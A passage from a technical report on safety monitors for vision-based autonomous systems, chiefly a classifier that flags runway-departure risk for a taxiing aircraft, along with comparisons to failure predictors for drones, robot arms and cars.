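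The braking was so gentle that, at 25 images per second, the aircraft would take 20 seconds and 50 m to stop from 5 m/s even if the monitor flagged every image. Harder braking might have prevented more failures, but it would also make false alarms more disruptive. Unlike Fallback-Safe MPC, this fallback does not guarantee a safe stop, because the aircraft may be a second from the edge by the time an image is in the tube.

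The researchers' aircraft model may overstate how much slowing down helps. In their equations, the turning rate depends only on the steering command, so a slower aircraft makes a tighter turn. In the nose-wheel model used earlier in this report, the turning rate falls with speed, so slowing down doesn't change the aircraft's path unless it stops. A slowed aircraft might also leave the runway after the eight seconds that the tube covers.

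The classifier added about 10 milliseconds per image, slowing the system from 33 images per second to 25, which is fast enough for taxiing.

Chakraborty and colleagues reduced the share of states in the tube to 14.83% with a new classifier and the same slowing rule. They also tried switching to noisy GPS estimates of position and heading whenever the classifier flagged an image, which made the tube much smaller. But an aircraft with a reliable GPS position could use it to check the CTE all the time, as in the Collins design, and would then depend much less on the classifier.

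### Failures missing from the training data

The classifier made most of its mistakes near the boundary of the tube. Two images there can look almost identical even though one aircraft barely stays on the runway and the other goes slightly off it. Gupta and colleagues suggest also using earlier images, because they could show which way the aircraft is drifting.

More seriously, the classifier was poor at predicting the TaxiNet failures caused by yellow lines on a test runway. None of the training runways had yellow lines. A novelty monitor might have detected the lines without any examples of them, though it would also have flagged harmless ones. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) argues that listing every possible failure is infeasible for robots that learn from demonstrations. Its monitor learned without examples of failure and detected failures accurately.

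Calibration did not make the classifier reliable in new conditions. Chakraborty and colleagues set its threshold on 40,000 held-out images from the training conditions, aiming to catch 99.5% of dangerous images. They ranked scores from dangerous cases, as Sinha and colleagues did, but used individual images instead of one image per run. At 5 p.m. in clear weather at Newark, the classifier missed 1.9% of dangerous images, almost four times the 0.5% target. At San Francisco it caught 99.9%, but its accuracy fell to 72% in clear weather and 70% under cloud. Nearly all the errors were false alarms. If a quarter of the images were dangerous, the classifier flagged nearly two in five safe ones.

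Recalibrating with images from the test conditions raised average recall from 99.2% to 99.5%, but accuracy at San Francisco fell further, to 67% and 65%. A new threshold can restore the target recall at a new airport, but doing this without more false alarms requires a better classifier.

The researchers also used the failures to improve TaxiNet itself. Retraining it on dangerous images from Grant County reduced the volume of the tube by 20% and the network's average estimation error at Atlanta by 10%. However, the retrained network did worse than the original in some states, and the aircraft still failed at Atlanta where another runway merged from the right.

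### Labels from whole runs

A grid becomes impractical as the state gains variables, because each added variable with 101 values makes the grid 101 times as large. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to approximate V, with the time of day and cloud cover as additional inputs. They needed a separate network for each runway because training one network for all five was unstable.

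Engineers can avoid computing a tube by recording whole runs and labelling each one as a success or a failure. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, did this for a drone avoiding obstacles and a robot arm grasping objects. Their monitor's average error rate on new runs is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

C + √[(D + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

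where C is the error rate on the N training runs and D measures how far training moved the monitor from a starting point fixed in advance. With D = 5 and δ = 0.01, the second term adds 8.3 percentage points for 1,000 runs and 2.7 for 10,000. The researchers also derived separate bounds for false alarms and misses, and the bounds were close to the measured rates. As in the scheme of Sinha and colleagues, only the runs have to be independent. The bounds hold only if new runs come from the same range of environments, so yellow lines would still be a problem.

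The outcome of a run does not show when the failure began. *ReAP* (2026), a monitor for robot arms, handles this by labelling every image in a successful run 0 and raising the label steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed run, so the image halfway through gets 0.5. People then do not have to mark where each failure starts, but the method would work poorly for sudden faults in taxiing. If a shadow caused the network to make an error only near the end of a run, many ordinary images before it would have high risk labels.

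In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) predict the probability that a car will stay on its track for a given number of future images. Their monitor needs neither the car's position nor a model of its motion. They tested it on a simulated racing car and on Donkey Cars, the small physical cars described earlier. Changed conditions make the predicted probabilities unreliable, so they let part of the monitor adapt to new, unlabeled images, which substantially reduced its false positives.

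*System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-part system for road driving. A monitor reports a likely perception error, such as the position of a car that the system has missed, and a second program, SPARQ, estimates whether the planned path is still safe. On recorded drives from which the researchers had removed cars, SPARQ had a false-positive rate of 8.1% and a false-negative rate of 8.5%. A similar system for taxiing would need a first monitor that estimates the size and direction of the error in the CTE, and a novelty score provides neither.
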